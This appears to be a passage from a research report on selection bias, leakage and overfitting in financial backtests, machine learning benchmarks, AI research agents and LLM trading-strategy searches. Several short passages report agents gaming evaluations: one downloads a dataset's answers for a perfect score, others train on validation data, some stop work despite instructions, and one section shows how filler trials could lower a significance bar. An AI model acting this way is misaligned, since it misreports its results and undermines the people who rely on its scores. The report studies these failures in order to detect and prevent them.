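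Predictors of the whole stock market have a much worse record. Chen and Zimmermann review work by Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, who re-examined 21 predictors that had seemed to forecast the market's return in real time. Only 10 still showed any predictive power in the new tests. Six were significant at the 5% level and none at the 1% level. A market predictor makes only one forecast a month, compared with the thousands of comparisons made by a predictor that ranks individual shares.

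### New test sets for old benchmarks

In 2018 and 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that machine learning researchers had reused for years. They followed the original image collection procedures as closely as they could. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, accuracy was 3–15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11–14% lower on the new ImageNet images, but the models ranked in almost the same order as before.

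Recht and colleagues found that the newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images. Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old images came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new images for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 points for ImageNet. Overfitting to the old images should have produced the opposite pattern, because the developers of the newest models had seen the most test results. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder, not that reuse had inflated the old scores. However, a bias that raised every model's old score by the same amount would leave the order unchanged, so the stable ranking does not rule out some general inflation.

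Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of harder test data. Contestants see their scores on one part of the test data throughout the competition, and the organiser uses another part only once, for the final ranking. Both parts usually come from the same source, so a large gap between the two scores suggests overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than 100 competitions and found little overfitting. Contestants evidently did not exploit their scores as fully as the majority-vote attack does.

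In 2024, researchers led by the company Scale AI ran a similar check on language models. They wrote more than 1,000 new school arithmetic problems, called GSM1k, to match the style and difficulty of the older GSM8K benchmark. Some families of models lost up to 8% in accuracy on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little. Models that could more easily reproduce the old problems tended to lose more, so memorisation probably caused part of the drop.

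### Training on the test problems

Memorising test problems is a form of leakage and can inflate scores far more than selection does. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained small language models on the public test questions of HELM-lite, a set of ten benchmarks. A model with about 69 million parameters scored 89.7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on its questions. The best score on the public leaderboard was 80.9%, from the far larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

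The small model scored below 3% on each of the other nine benchmarks, and 6.8% when Hasan and colleagues trained it on nine benchmarks and tested it on the tenth. These were different tasks rather than new questions of the same kind, so the low scores also reflect the model's limited ability.

When 100 equally good versions are tested on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the best one gains only about 4 percentage points by luck. If a score drops by much more than that on fresh problems of the same kind and difficulty, memorised answers are a more likely cause than choosing among a modest number of versions.

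Faulty grading can also make a benchmark unreliable. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects. Epoch AI's "SWE-bench Verified" (September 2026) reports that OpenAI judged in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Some of the tasks had appeared in models' training data, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Neither flaw comes from repeated scoring, and new tasks with equally faulty tests would fix only the training data flaw.

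### Why finance shows larger declines

Much of the difference between the two fields comes from how widely true skill varies compared with the noise in the scores. Chen and Zimmermann's formula applies to any group of versions if true skill and noise are both normally distributed. If the noise has standard deviation σ and true skill has τ, luck makes up σ²/(σ² + τ²) of the winner's expected lead over the average version.

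| What the developer compares | Noise (σ) | Spread of true skill (τ) | Luck's share of the winner's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image models, 50,000 images | 0.2 percentage points | 5 percentage points | 0.2% |
| Published return predictors (t-statistics) | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Trading strategies, 10.7-year backtests (Sharpe ratios) | 0.31 | 0.3 | 52% |
| Forecasters built on different models, 200 questions (Brier scores) | 0.0033 | 0.01 | 10% |
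| Prompts for one model, 200 questions (Brier scores) | 0.0033 | 0.003 | 55% |

Only the spread for published predictors is estimated from data. The other spreads are plausible values chosen for illustration, and the noise for forecasters comes from the earlier Brier example. The table shows why a ranking of image models can stay reliable after years of reusing the test set, while a ranking of similar trading strategies may be largely luck. There are so many images, and the models differ so much, that random variation in the test set can rarely change their order.

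More test data makes a score less noisy, but a trader has to wait for it. Adding 50,000 images to a 50,000-image test set would halve the variance of an image model's score. Halving the variance of a Sharpe ratio from a ten-year backtest would take another ten years of prices, and the market may have changed by then.

Competition also reduces returns in finance. When investors learn that a type of share is underpriced, they buy it, and the price rises until most of the profit is gone. In image recognition, publishing a model does not make the photographs harder to classify. Recht and colleagues could also try to recreate the original conditions, while most of these finance studies take their fresh data from later years. Other finance studies use foreign markets or the years before the original sample, but trading conditions differ there too.

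Finance studies usually measure how far returns fell, while machine learning studies emphasise whether the order of the models changed. Measured by the size of the drop, ImageNet models did noticeably worse on new images. Published return predictors did fairly well at keeping their order, since both Falck and colleagues and Jensen and colleagues found that the strongest predictors tended to remain stronger than the others. A researcher who wants the best image model needs only the order to hold, but an investor can lose money on the best of a hundred strategies if its return has fallen below the cost of trading.

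### Which reasons apply to forecasting world events

How much forecasting scores are inflated depends on what developers compare. Differences between language models can be large enough to exceed the noise, as in the fourth row of the table, but differences between prompts for one model are often much smaller. A developer who picks the best prompt on 200 questions may therefore gain more from luck than from skill. The table treats the questions as independent, so it understates luck's share when many of them are related.

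If most of the answers to a set of forecasting questions depend on a few major events, the test is more like forecasting the whole stock market than ranking thousands of shares each month, even if it has many questions. The record of predictors for the whole market is a useful warning for such tests.

Competition matters less for most forecasts, because predicting an election or an earthquake rarely affects the event. It matters more when developers measure a forecaster's lead over a prediction market. Suppose a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.14 and the market has 0.16. If traders adopt similar AI systems, the market may improve to 0.14, and the forecaster would lose its lead even though its accuracy has not changed.

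Fresh questions usually come from later months, so changes in the world can also affect scores on them. A developer could instead set aside a random share of questions from the original period, as Kaggle's organisers do with their data. If the developer kept related questions on the same side of the split, this would show whether luck had helped the winning version get chosen, but not whether that version merely suited the period.

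### Separating selection from other causes

When a system does worse on fresh data, the decline combines the effects of selection, leakage, a favourable test period and real change. Finance studies have a further limitation because they cover only the strategies that banks launched and the predictors that journals published. Liu's data, for example, omit strategies that banks developed but rejected.

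A developer can learn more by keeping the original version and scoring it on the same fresh questions. Suppose the original has a Brier score of 0.150 on the old questions and 0.160 on the new ones, while the version that won the search goes from 0.140 to 0.158. The winner's score worsened by 0.018 and the original's by 0.010. The original's decline probably reflects harder questions or a change in the world, since nobody chose it for its score on the old questions.

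The winner's lead has shrunk from 0.010 to 0.002, and selection could explain the 0.008 drop. The drop could also have occurred because the winner had a better search tool that found leaked answers to the old questions, or a habit that suited the old period, such as predicting that little will change. The new questions also add noise, so a developer needs many of them to measure a difference this small.

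Testing both versions on several later periods would help show why the lead shrinks, following the same logic as Chen and Zimmermann's timing argument. If the lead shrinks at once and then stays stable, selection or leakage is the more likely cause. If it shrinks gradually, the conditions that suited the winner have probably changed. To distinguish selection from leakage, the developer would still need to check what information the winner had found, or run an experiment that varies only the number of trials.

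## Controlled experiments on tuning and AI research agents

In a controlled experiment, researchers can vary how a developer chooses between versions while keeping the data and models the same, so they can measure selection bias without confusing it with the effects of harder questions or a changing world. Recent experiments of this kind used standard machine learning tasks, such as classifying images, rather than forecasts of world events. They mostly found that reusing a test inflates scores only a little, as long as every version is scored on the same test and none can train on the answers.

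### Tuning on the test set

Before training a model, a developer chooses hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert compared choosing hyperparameters by the model's score on validation data with choosing them by its score on the test set. They used CIFAR-10 images, MNIST-1D (a small benchmark of digit-shaped signals) and three GLUE language tasks (CoLA, MRPC and RTE).

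Each run had four steps:

1. Draw a training set at random, and divide the leftover examples equally between a validation set and a test set.
2. Train 30 models of the same type, each with randomly chosen settings.
3. Find the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score.
4. Compare the test scores of these two models.

Suppose two developers choose from the same 30 trained models. Model A has the highest validation score, 82%, and scores 80% on the test set. Model B scores 81% on the validation data and has the highest test score, 83%. The developer who tunes on validation data picks A and reports 80%, while the one who tunes on the test set picks B and reports 83%. The gain of 3 percentage points comes only from the method of choosing, and it can never be negative because the second developer always picks the highest test score.

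Fregonara and colleagues did 30 runs for each of eight types of model on each benchmark, which took 36,000 trained models. Averaged over the eight types, the results were:

| Benchmark | Test examples | Gain from tuning on the test set (points) | Run-to-run variation (points) | Runs with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 48% |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 20% |
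| MRPC | 750 | 1.28 | 1.34 | 13% |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.13 | 2.18 | 41% |
| RTE | 509 | 1.80 | 2.26 | 26% |

Run-to-run variation is the standard deviation of the validation-tuned model's test accuracy over the 30 runs, each with new data splits and random settings. The average gain was smaller than this in 35 of the 40 combinations of model type and benchmark. In nearly all the runs with no gain, both methods picked the same model.

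This comparison makes the gain look less harmful than it is, because random variation averages out over many runs, while tuning on the test set only raises the score.

Rankings hardly changed when every model was tuned the same way. On three benchmarks, the eight model types finished in the same order under both tuning methods. On MRPC and CoLA, one neighbouring pair swapped places, but the pair's validation-tuned accuracies differed by only 0.30 points on MRPC and 0.14 on CoLA. On each of the five benchmarks, the same type came first under both methods.

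Rankings are much less reliable when only some developers tune on the test set. On MNIST-1D, MRPC and RTE, the runner-up's test-tuned score is higher than the winner's validation-tuned score, so the runner-up would have come first if only its developer had tuned on the test set.

The measured gains were 1.8 points on RTE and 0.12 on CIFAR-10. For 30 independent and equally good models, the formula for the best of N equal versions gives larger gains, about 4.3 and 0.5 points. Fregonara and colleagues point out that one setting often scores best on both halves of the data because it really is better, and that models trained in similar ways make similar mistakes.

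They also scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 similar images that Recht and colleagues had collected separately. The validation-tuned models averaged 86.16% and the test-tuned models 86.12%. The test-tuned models' advantage disappeared on these images, as one would expect if it came from luck.

Random search does not use earlier scores, so this experiment measures the luck of picking the best of many versions but not adaptive reuse. It also covers only one search by one team, whereas many teams reuse a public benchmark for years. Most searches tried only 30 settings. A follow-up with 100 settings and larger test sets gave similar results, but for only one type of model.

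### When more tuning leads to a worse choice

An inflated score does little harm if the developer still picks the best version. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied a more costly failure, in which further tuning replaces a good version with a worse one. At any point in a search, the leader is the version with the best validation score so far. Overtuning occurs when the current leader does worse on new data than an earlier leader. Schneider and colleagues measure it relative to what tuning had achieved:

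relative overtuning = (final leader's test error − lowest test error of any leader) / (first version's test error − lowest test error of any leader)

Suppose the first version has a test error of 20%, a later leader reaches 15%, and the final leader has 16%. Relative overtuning is 0.2, because the search lost a fifth of its improvement. If the final leader instead has an error of 21%, relative overtuning is 1.2, and the developer would have done better to keep the first version.

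Schneider and colleagues calculated this for tuning runs from seven earlier studies. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, 70% had less than 0.1, and about 10% had more than 1. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning barely improved the test score at any stage, because the measure becomes unstable when the possible improvement is close to zero. Results varied between studies, from almost no overtuning in one to some overtuning in more than half of the runs in two others.

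In one of these studies, researchers ran 14,400 searches, each testing 500 settings, and varied the amount of data, model type and validation method. The odds of overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. Repeated cross-validation, which averages scores over many splits of the data, reduced the odds by 38% compared with a single validation set. Longer searches raised the odds, but the effect levelled off.

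When overtuning occurred, it was less than half as large with log loss, which grades probabilities, as with accuracy, which counts right and wrong answers. But it occurred slightly more often with log loss. The smaller size is mildly encouraging for AI forecasters, since developers grade them on probabilities too.

Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with two optimisers that use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Both optimisers overtuned slightly more often, but when they did, the overtuning was about a quarter smaller. One of them also found settings that did slightly better on new data. Adaptive reuse therefore did not cause the severe overfitting that worst-case theory allows, possibly because these optimisers fit a smooth curve through many noisy scores, which reduces the influence of any single lucky result.

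### Can a fresh agent repeat the result?

AI research agents can make much larger changes than an optimiser, because they can rewrite the whole program that trains a model. Bertran and colleagues tested whether such agents overfit when they search freely. They gave an agent called the explorer a training set and a starting program for each of eight tasks, which ranged from census data and film reviews to image generation. In each of up to several hundred rounds, the explorer changed the program, trained a model and saw its validation score. The researchers saved a checkpoint each time the score reached a new best.

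A second agent then read the explorer's logs and code and summarised the winning method in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent received only this summary, the training data and some basic code, without access to the validation data or the explorer's program. If the explorer's method relied on many quirks of the validation set, the summary could not include them all, so the fresh agent should score noticeably worse than the explorer.

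The fresh agents came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, at 38 of the 41 checkpoints. Of the three failures, two were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Doubling the limit to 64 tokens also gave 38 successes. The explorers' scores on a separate holdout set, which no agent could see, stayed close to their validation scores throughout.

Such short summaries can work because the fresh agent already knows a lot about machine learning. One 64-token summary for the film reviews names a standard language model and lists a few settings, such as the learning rate and batch size. In another test, an explorer had made about 30 unusual choices while training a language model. Fresh agents could still reproduce the explorer's performance from 16-token summaries, but they did much worse with 8-token summaries, which left out important settings.

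Bertran and colleagues also gave fresh agents a blank summary on six of the tasks. These agents did about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the real summaries did contain useful discoveries. But the 5% tolerance is generous. On the film reviews, agents with a blank summary averaged 91.1% accuracy, while a full search with one-bit feedback ended at 94.3%. A blank summary would probably have passed the test there, which suggests the method can miss a few points of inflation.

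Some explorers got only the Ladder's one-bit feedback, which told them whether a new model was the best so far. They did as well on the holdout data as explorers that saw exact scores, or slightly better. There were three runs per task for each kind of feedback. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the explorers were often choosing between very different methods, whose effects were large enough that a yes or no was sufficient.

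### Pushing agents to exploit the validation data

To check that the method could detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues then tried to cause it. They let the explorers read the validation examples and answers, and told them that their only goal was to maximise validation accuracy. On some tasks they also made the validation set much smaller or added wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, for example, they used 200 validation images instead of 5,000 and mislabelled 10% of the training and validation images.

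The explorers soon began training on the validation data. At 38 of the 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Fresh agents with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer at every one of those 38 checkpoints. They also failed at 6 of the 64 checkpoints that showed no overfitting, a false alarm rate of 9%.

If a fresh agent fails to reproduce a result, that is therefore a good sign that the original agent trained on the answers, which is closer to leakage than to selection bias. The stress test does not establish that the method can detect selection bias, because a lucky choice may be easy to describe. For example, if the test period happened to be quiet, a search might settle on a prompt that tells the forecaster to assume little will change. A fresh agent could follow that instruction and would get the same inflated score on the same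 questions.

### Do agents get worse when they search for longer?

MLE-bench is a benchmark of 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent trains a model and submits predictions for each competition, and the benchmark compares its results with the human contestants'. The original reference agent won medals in 16.9% of the competitions, according to *ScienceFlow* (2026), and later agents have done far better.

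In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) set out to explain a finding by Toledo and colleagues (2025) that agents' medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had picked their final submission by test score instead of validation score. Toledo and colleagues blamed overfitting to the validation data, which they expected to get worse as agents searched for longer. But part of the difference must come from luck on the test set, because picking the highest test score also means picking the best of many noisy scores.

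Hambardzumyan and colleagues, whose team at Meta includes Toledo, suspected a different cause. In the earlier system, each agent divided the data in its own way and reported its own score. One version might have faced easy validation examples and another hard ones, and some programs calculated their scores wrongly. The new system, AIRA2, uses a fixed and hidden evaluation instead:

1. The researchers randomly divide the labelled data once, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice.
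2. The agents see only the training labels. A separate program scores every version on the same search set and returns only the score.
3. When the search ends, the system picks the version with the best score on the final 10%, which played no part in the search.
4. The competition's test set determines the result.

The researchers ran AIRA2 for 72 hours on 30 of the competitions, three times each. They then repeated the experiment with the agents' own scoring in place of the hidden evaluation. The results below are percentile ranks, where 100 means beating every human entry. Their standard errors are about 3.5 to 4.3.

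| Search time | Fixed, hidden evaluation | Agents' own scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 59.9 | 43.4 |
| 24 hours | 71.8 | 56.8 |
| 72 hours | 76.0 | 56.3 |

The fixed evaluation raised the result by 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 points at 72 hours, even though it kept a fifth of the labelled data out of training. When the agents used their own scoring, two more days of search brought no gain. The result fell by half a point between 24 and 72 hours, which is well within the margin of error, though Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe it as a decline after an early peak.

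They then checked whether the agents had overfitted to the search set. Test results kept improving as the search went on, whereas overfitting should have made versions picked by their search score do worse and worse on the test set. It also made little difference whether the final version was picked on the search set or on the untouched 10%, although with overfitting the second method should have done clearly better. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy scoring, rather than memorised data, explained the earlier decline, but they expect that overfitting may become a problem with more computing power.

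This conclusion does not rule out selection bias, because picking a version that got an easy validation split is a form of selection bias. When each version is scored on its own split, its score depends partly on how hard that split was, so the search tends to select versions that got easy ones. Scoring every version on the same fixed search set removes this source of luck, as a paired comparison does.

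Scoring errors can be even more damaging. One agent had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Its program stored the correct answers as words but configured the scoring function for numbers, and the function returned an error of zero whatever the model predicted. A search that selects versions by this score will never replace that one. Repeating the test on new data would not help if the new data went through the same faulty code.

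The experiment fixed the splits, hid the labels and moved the scoring out of the agents' control all at once, so it does not show how much each change contributed. The gain could come mostly from preventing a few disastrous errors or from reducing noise in ordinary scores. The only part of the new evaluation that got its own comparison was the separate set used for the final choice, and that set seems to have mattered little.

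Hiding the labels also fails when the answers are available elsewhere. On a second benchmark of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11. The researchers then read the code and had concerns about 5 of the 11. For a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset and built a table of the correct answers, which gave it a perfect score.

### Newer results on long searches

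*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) also links consistent scoring to better choices of submission. Agents had 24 hours to work on MLE-bench tasks. When each attempt started from scratch, the submission with the best validation score was 6.8 percentile points below the one with the best test score, compared with only 1.9 points when a single agent worked continuously. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that the single agent kept reusing the same validation code, which made its scores easier to compare. They did not test this explanation separately, and the two setups differ in other ways.

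They also ran three agents side by side on 14 of the tasks. The best available submission's score rose from 69.3 to 71.8, but the chosen submission's score rose only from 66.5 to 67.8. When the three agents could also send each other messages, the best submission scored 68.6 and the chosen one 58.9. A larger search can therefore produce better versions that the developer can't identify. However, the margins of error are several points wide, and the best test score is partly due to luck.

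Long searches can still improve results on unseen data. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six research agents on 18 machine learning problems, with 100 steps per run and 324 runs in total. The agents saw only validation scores, and the benchmark scored the final choice once on separate test data. A simple agent that kept a change only if it raised the validation score improved the test score by an average of 0.192, where 1 is the full range of the score. The best agent, which used a much more complex search, averaged 0.193. These averages count any result worse than the starting program as zero, so they leave out how much worse those results were.

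Agents can also get worse during a long search for reasons unrelated to the test data. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which coding agents at first improved faster than repeated independent attempts, then fell behind as their sessions grew. The paper treats this as a problem with handling a long history, not as overfitting. In one of its own runs, agents repeatedly declared their solutions optimal and stopped working, despite instructions to continue. A developer who sees progress stall should therefore check what the agent is doing before attributing the stall to overfitting on the validation set.

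### What carries over to forecasting

Consistent evaluation should help forecasters at least as much as it helps research agents. A developer can give every version the same questions, forecast dates and stored search results, and run the scoring code separately. In the earlier Brier example, where all versions answer the same 200 questions, the noise that differs between versions is about 0.0033 per version. If each version instead got its own 200 questions, the noise would be about 0.017, assuming calibrated forecasts of 80%. The best of 100 equally good versions would then look about 0.043 better than it is, instead of 0.008.

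Hiding the outcomes is harder because they are public. A forecaster with open web search could look them up, much as AIRA2 found the answers to the financial questions.

The small inflation that Fregonara and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to forecasting tests, which often have only a few hundred questions. Their results on RTE, which has about 500 test examples, are more comparable. But different settings on RTE still produced models of clearly different quality, and in a quarter of the runs the same model scored best on both sets. Prompts for one language model often differ less in quality, so the inflation would be closer to the full amount the formula gives.

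With a small question set, AIRA2's three-way split also leaves few questions for guiding the search. If there were 300 resolved questions, it would leave 30, and the best of 100 equally good prompts would look about 0.021 better in Brier score by luck. That is more than most real improvements to a prompt. A developer who only edits prompts needs no training set and could use 150 questions for the search and 150 for a final check, which would reduce the gain from luck to about 0.0095.

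Fregonara and colleagues, Bertran and colleagues, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues split most or all of their data at random. Random splits work less well when one event settles many questions. For example, a version of a forecasting system that leans towards the winner of an election would do well on both parts of the split, so the check that found no overfitting in AIRA2 would find none in this version either.

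Reproduction from a short summary has the same limitation. It could expose a prompt that contains hundreds of remembered outcomes, because they would not fit into 32 tokens. It could not expose a prompt that relies on one fact about the period, such as falling interest rates.

A developer could adapt the paired design of Fregonara and colleagues to measure these effects separately. They would score 30 prompts on two sets of questions from the same months, keeping related questions in the same set, and on a third set from a later period. If the prompt that scores best on the first set loses its lead on the second, it probably won by luck on particular questions. If it keeps its lead on the second set but loses it on the third, it probably benefited from something about those months. The developer would need to repeat this over several pairs of periods.

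## What AI agents find when they search for trading strategies

Researchers have applied finance's corrections for selection bias to language models that search for trading strategies. A model can propose a hundred strategies in about an hour, and a program can record every backtest, so researchers can count the trials instead of guessing.

### A search that counts its own trials

In an August 2026 study, Gençay built a system in which a language model proposes a trading strategy, a program backtests it with realistic trading costs, and a log records the score. The model cannot write code, so it assembles each strategy from a fixed list of parts, such as a share's price change over a chosen number of days. Every strategy must run through this program, which ensures that every scored trial is recorded. The log then determines the threshold used in the deflated Sharpe ratio, for which a value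 of 0.95 counts as a pass.

In the main search, GPT-4.1 received backtest results for 453 large US companies from 2017 to 2021, but none from 2022 to 2025. It proposed 100 strategies while twenty rotating hints, such as momentum (buying shares that have risen), guided its search. The best strategy bet against recent price moves, using trading volume as a second signal. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.69, higher than the 1.15 from holding the shares. But the best of 102 unskilled trials with the same spread of scores would average 1.21, so the deflated Sharpe ratio was only 0.86. Over the next four years, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18.

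Gençay repeated the search with Claude Sonnet 5, then ran a smaller search on 39 exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold assets such as shares, bonds and gold. The later period was 2022–2025 for the shares and 2017–2025 for the ETFs and gold.

| Data | Strategy | Sharpe ratio, search period | Sharpe ratio, later period | Return, later period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | GPT-4.1's best | 1.69 | 0.18 | 5% |
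| US shares | Claude Sonnet 5's best | 0.44 | −0.33 | −29% |
| US shares | Holding the shares | 1.15 | 0.60 | 41% |
| ETFs | Agent's best | 0.37 | −0.23 | −21% |
| ETFs | Holding all 39 funds | 0.33 | 0.71 | 108% |
| ETFs | Holding an S&P 500 fund | 0.42 | 0.85 | 249% |
| Gold | Human trader's system | 0.33 | −0.12 | −13% |
| Gold | Holding gold | 0.38 | 1.04 | 257% |

Gençay certifies a strategy when the 95% interval for its later Sharpe ratio excludes zero. No strategy found by an agent met this standard, but the S&P 500 fund, the mix of all 39 funds and gold each did over the nine later years. A portfolio with random weights made 23% over the same years, so a profit on unseen data is weak evidence of skill.

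The human trader, Gençay, had traded gold with a set of weekly rules. The system made money from 2007 to 2016, then stayed out of the market or bet against gold during much of a long rise in its price. It did significantly worse than holding gold.

Many of these rejections mean only that the evidence was too weak. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of data before its measured ratio is likely to be two standard errors above zero, and the test on US shares covered only four years. In five shorter searches of 18 trials each, GPT-4.1 repeatedly found similar strategies based on jumps in volatility. All five later earned 26–33%, with Sharpe ratios close to that of holding the shares, but their deflated Sharpe ratios were only 0.15 to 0.29.

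A strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio also depends on how the strategy was chosen. Holding the shares has a ratio of 0.99 as a benchmark fixed in advance, but the same returns would have a ratio of only 0.45 if holding had been the best strategy found in the 102-trial search.

The probability of backtest overfitting was an inconsistent warning sign. It was 0.80 for the ETF search, whose winner later lost money. It was only 0.01 for GPT-4.1's main search, because most of the other candidates were so poor that the winner still ranked above them after losing its edge.

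### Why a strategy that used future prices passed

To test the corrections, Gençay planted a strategy that used each share's return for the next day. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the search period and 51.5 in the later period, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00.

Corrections for selection test whether luck could explain a score. Over five years, luck moves an unskilled strategy's annual Sharpe ratio with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Even the best of 10⁸⁰ such strategies, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, would average less than 9. Luck therefore cannot explain a ratio of 35, but the test cannot distinguish skill from leakage. Testing on unseen data did not reveal the leakage either, because the planted strategy also used the next day's returns in the later period.

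A Sharpe ratio of 35 would make any trader suspicious. But if a smaller leak of future data raised a worthless strategy's ratio to 2.5, the strategy would pass the main search's threshold of 1.21 and look like an excellent discovery. Gençay protects against leaks by leaving future data out of the list of parts the model can use.

Leaks can also distort the correction for strategies without leaks. If the planted strategy had been one of the 102 trials, its extreme score would have widened the spread of scores enough to raise the threshold from 1.21 to about 9, so Gençay kept it out of the log.

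### Putting the bar inside the search

The August system applied its correction after each search ended. In November 2026, Gençay tested a version that recalculates the threshold after every trial. A new strategy becomes the current choice only if it beats the best score so far and passes the threshold. When the search ends, the system checks its choice against the final threshold and reports that it found nothing if the choice falls short.

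Gençay used the same two models to run 53 searches, most with about 100 trials each. The system enforced the bar in 37 searches and reported no discovery in 36 of them. The other 16 had no bar, and all of them reported a strategy. In every search, the 95% interval for the selected strategy's later Sharpe ratio included zero. The one strategy that cleared the bar had a later Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

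So the bar changed what the system reported but did not help it find better strategies. The experiment is weaker evidence that the bar was right to reject the strategies it did. A typical interval extended 0.9 on either side of the estimate, which rules out only very large edges. In a market with no good strategies to find, a bar that rejects everything will also look accurate. Gençay never planted a strategy with a real edge, so it is unknown how often the bar would reject a good one.

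In three exploratory searches, the bar may have excluded strategies that would have performed well later. When GPT-4.1 could also use data from company accounts, the searches without a bar chose strategies with a median later Sharpe ratio of 0.77, while the three matching searches with a bar reported no strategies.

Gençay also tried stopping a search once the bar had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. These searches ended after 8 or 9 trials and cost about $0.10 each, compared with $1.80 for a full search. Their strategies did about as well later as those from full searches, though the rule could miss good strategies if they tend to appear late.

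### A hundred trials, six to eight different strategies

The agents' candidates were far less varied than the number of trials suggests. Gençay compared the daily returns of all the candidates in each search and estimated that about 100 trials contained only 6 to 8 effectively independent return series. In the searches on US shares that had no bar, 43% of Claude Sonnet 5's candidates and about 62% of GPT-4.1's had returns that correlated at 0.95 or more with those of an earlier candidate.

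That estimate uses the eigenvalues of the correlation table. Another method uses only the average correlation ρ̄ between pairs of trials:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ̄)

With 100 trials and an average correlation of 0.05, this method gives about 17 effective trials. For the full searches it gave 10 to 32, more than the eigenvalue method did. The average correlation can be low even when the trials include groups of near copies, because low or negative correlations between groups offset the high ones within them.

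How trials are counted can decide whether a strategy passes. Gençay found that using an effective number of trials lowered the bar by 0.19 to 0.36. If the same reduction applied to the main August search, the winner's deflated Sharpe ratio would rise from 0.86 to between about 0.93 and 0.97, a range that includes the cutoff. The strategy later did poorly, so the stricter count was the better choice in this case.

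Another reason Gençay keeps the raw count in the live bar is that an agent could lower a bar based on an effective number by submitting more copies of the same strategy.

### How mediocre copies lower the bar

Even with the raw count of trials, an agent can lower the bar by adding trials with average scores, because these reduce the spread of scores faster than they increase K(N).

Suppose a search has 30 trials whose Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.45. K(30) is 2.07, so the bar is 0.93. The agent then adds 30 near copies that all score exactly the average. The standard deviation drops to 0.32, K rises to 2.35, and the bar falls to 0.74. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.8 would have failed before the copies were added, and the same strategy now passes.

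Gençay tested two defences against copies. The first sets a minimum variance of 0.12 before the search. The bar in the example then falls only to 0.81, so the strategy still fails. The second keeps the bar from ever falling. But an agent whose current choice has passed still has a mild incentive to submit filler instead of exploring, because new scores that widen the spread would permanently raise the bar, and its choice could then fail the final check.

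To measure the effect, Gençay replayed twelve recorded searches and inserted 30 mediocre near-copies at trial 30. Without a defence, the bar fell by a median of 0.18. It fell by 0.05 with the minimum variance and never fell with the second defence. After the insertion, new strategies cleared the bar in four of the twelve searches without a defence, and in only one search with each defence.

There is little evidence that agents learn this trick by themselves. A median of 69% of GPT-4.1's candidates were near copies when it could see an unprotected bar, compared with 65% when it could not see the bar and 64% with a bar that could not fall. Each median comes from only three searches, so the differences could easily be chance.

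### How other trading agents did

Both studies test the same system, which Gençay built, and the November study reused the August study's US shares and later years. This reuse is unlikely to have inflated the results, since almost nothing passed, but the studies do not independently confirm each other.

In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) re-tested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent. These agents use a language model to read prices and news and decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a share. Their developers had tested them on five or six assets for six months.

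The results were hard to reproduce even on the original dates. FinMem reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 for Tesla, while Li and colleagues got 0.93 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.40 with GPT-4o. Changes in the market cannot explain this gap, because both tests used the same share and dates. Possible causes include the choice of language model, random variation between runs, and trading costs, which Li and colleagues had to assume because earlier studies had not stated them exactly. For Amazon, however, GPT-4o-mini's result was slightly higher than the reported figure.

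Li and colleagues then tested the agents over 2004–2024. They used fixed rules to choose companies from historical lists of the S&P 500, including companies that later left the stock market. On 91 companies chosen at random, holding the shares had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for FinAgent and −0.25 for FinMem. Holding also did significantly better when the rules picked shares with strong recent returns or low volatility. The language models' training data probably covered many of these years, which should have helped the agents.

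This re-test shows that the original results depended heavily on a few shares and a few months. It cannot show how much the developers gained by choosing among versions, because nobody recorded the versions they tried. The agents may also have worked better on popular technology shares than on the wider market.

*Report2Alpha-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and Meng, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that agents can find real patterns. Four language models, including GPT-6.1-sol, each worked from seven brokers' research reports on Chinese shares. In each of seven rounds, a model could test up to 100 ideas for formulas that rank all the shares each day. The models received only backtests for 2022–2023. A fixed rule then selected formulas that had done well in those years and did not closely resemble each other.

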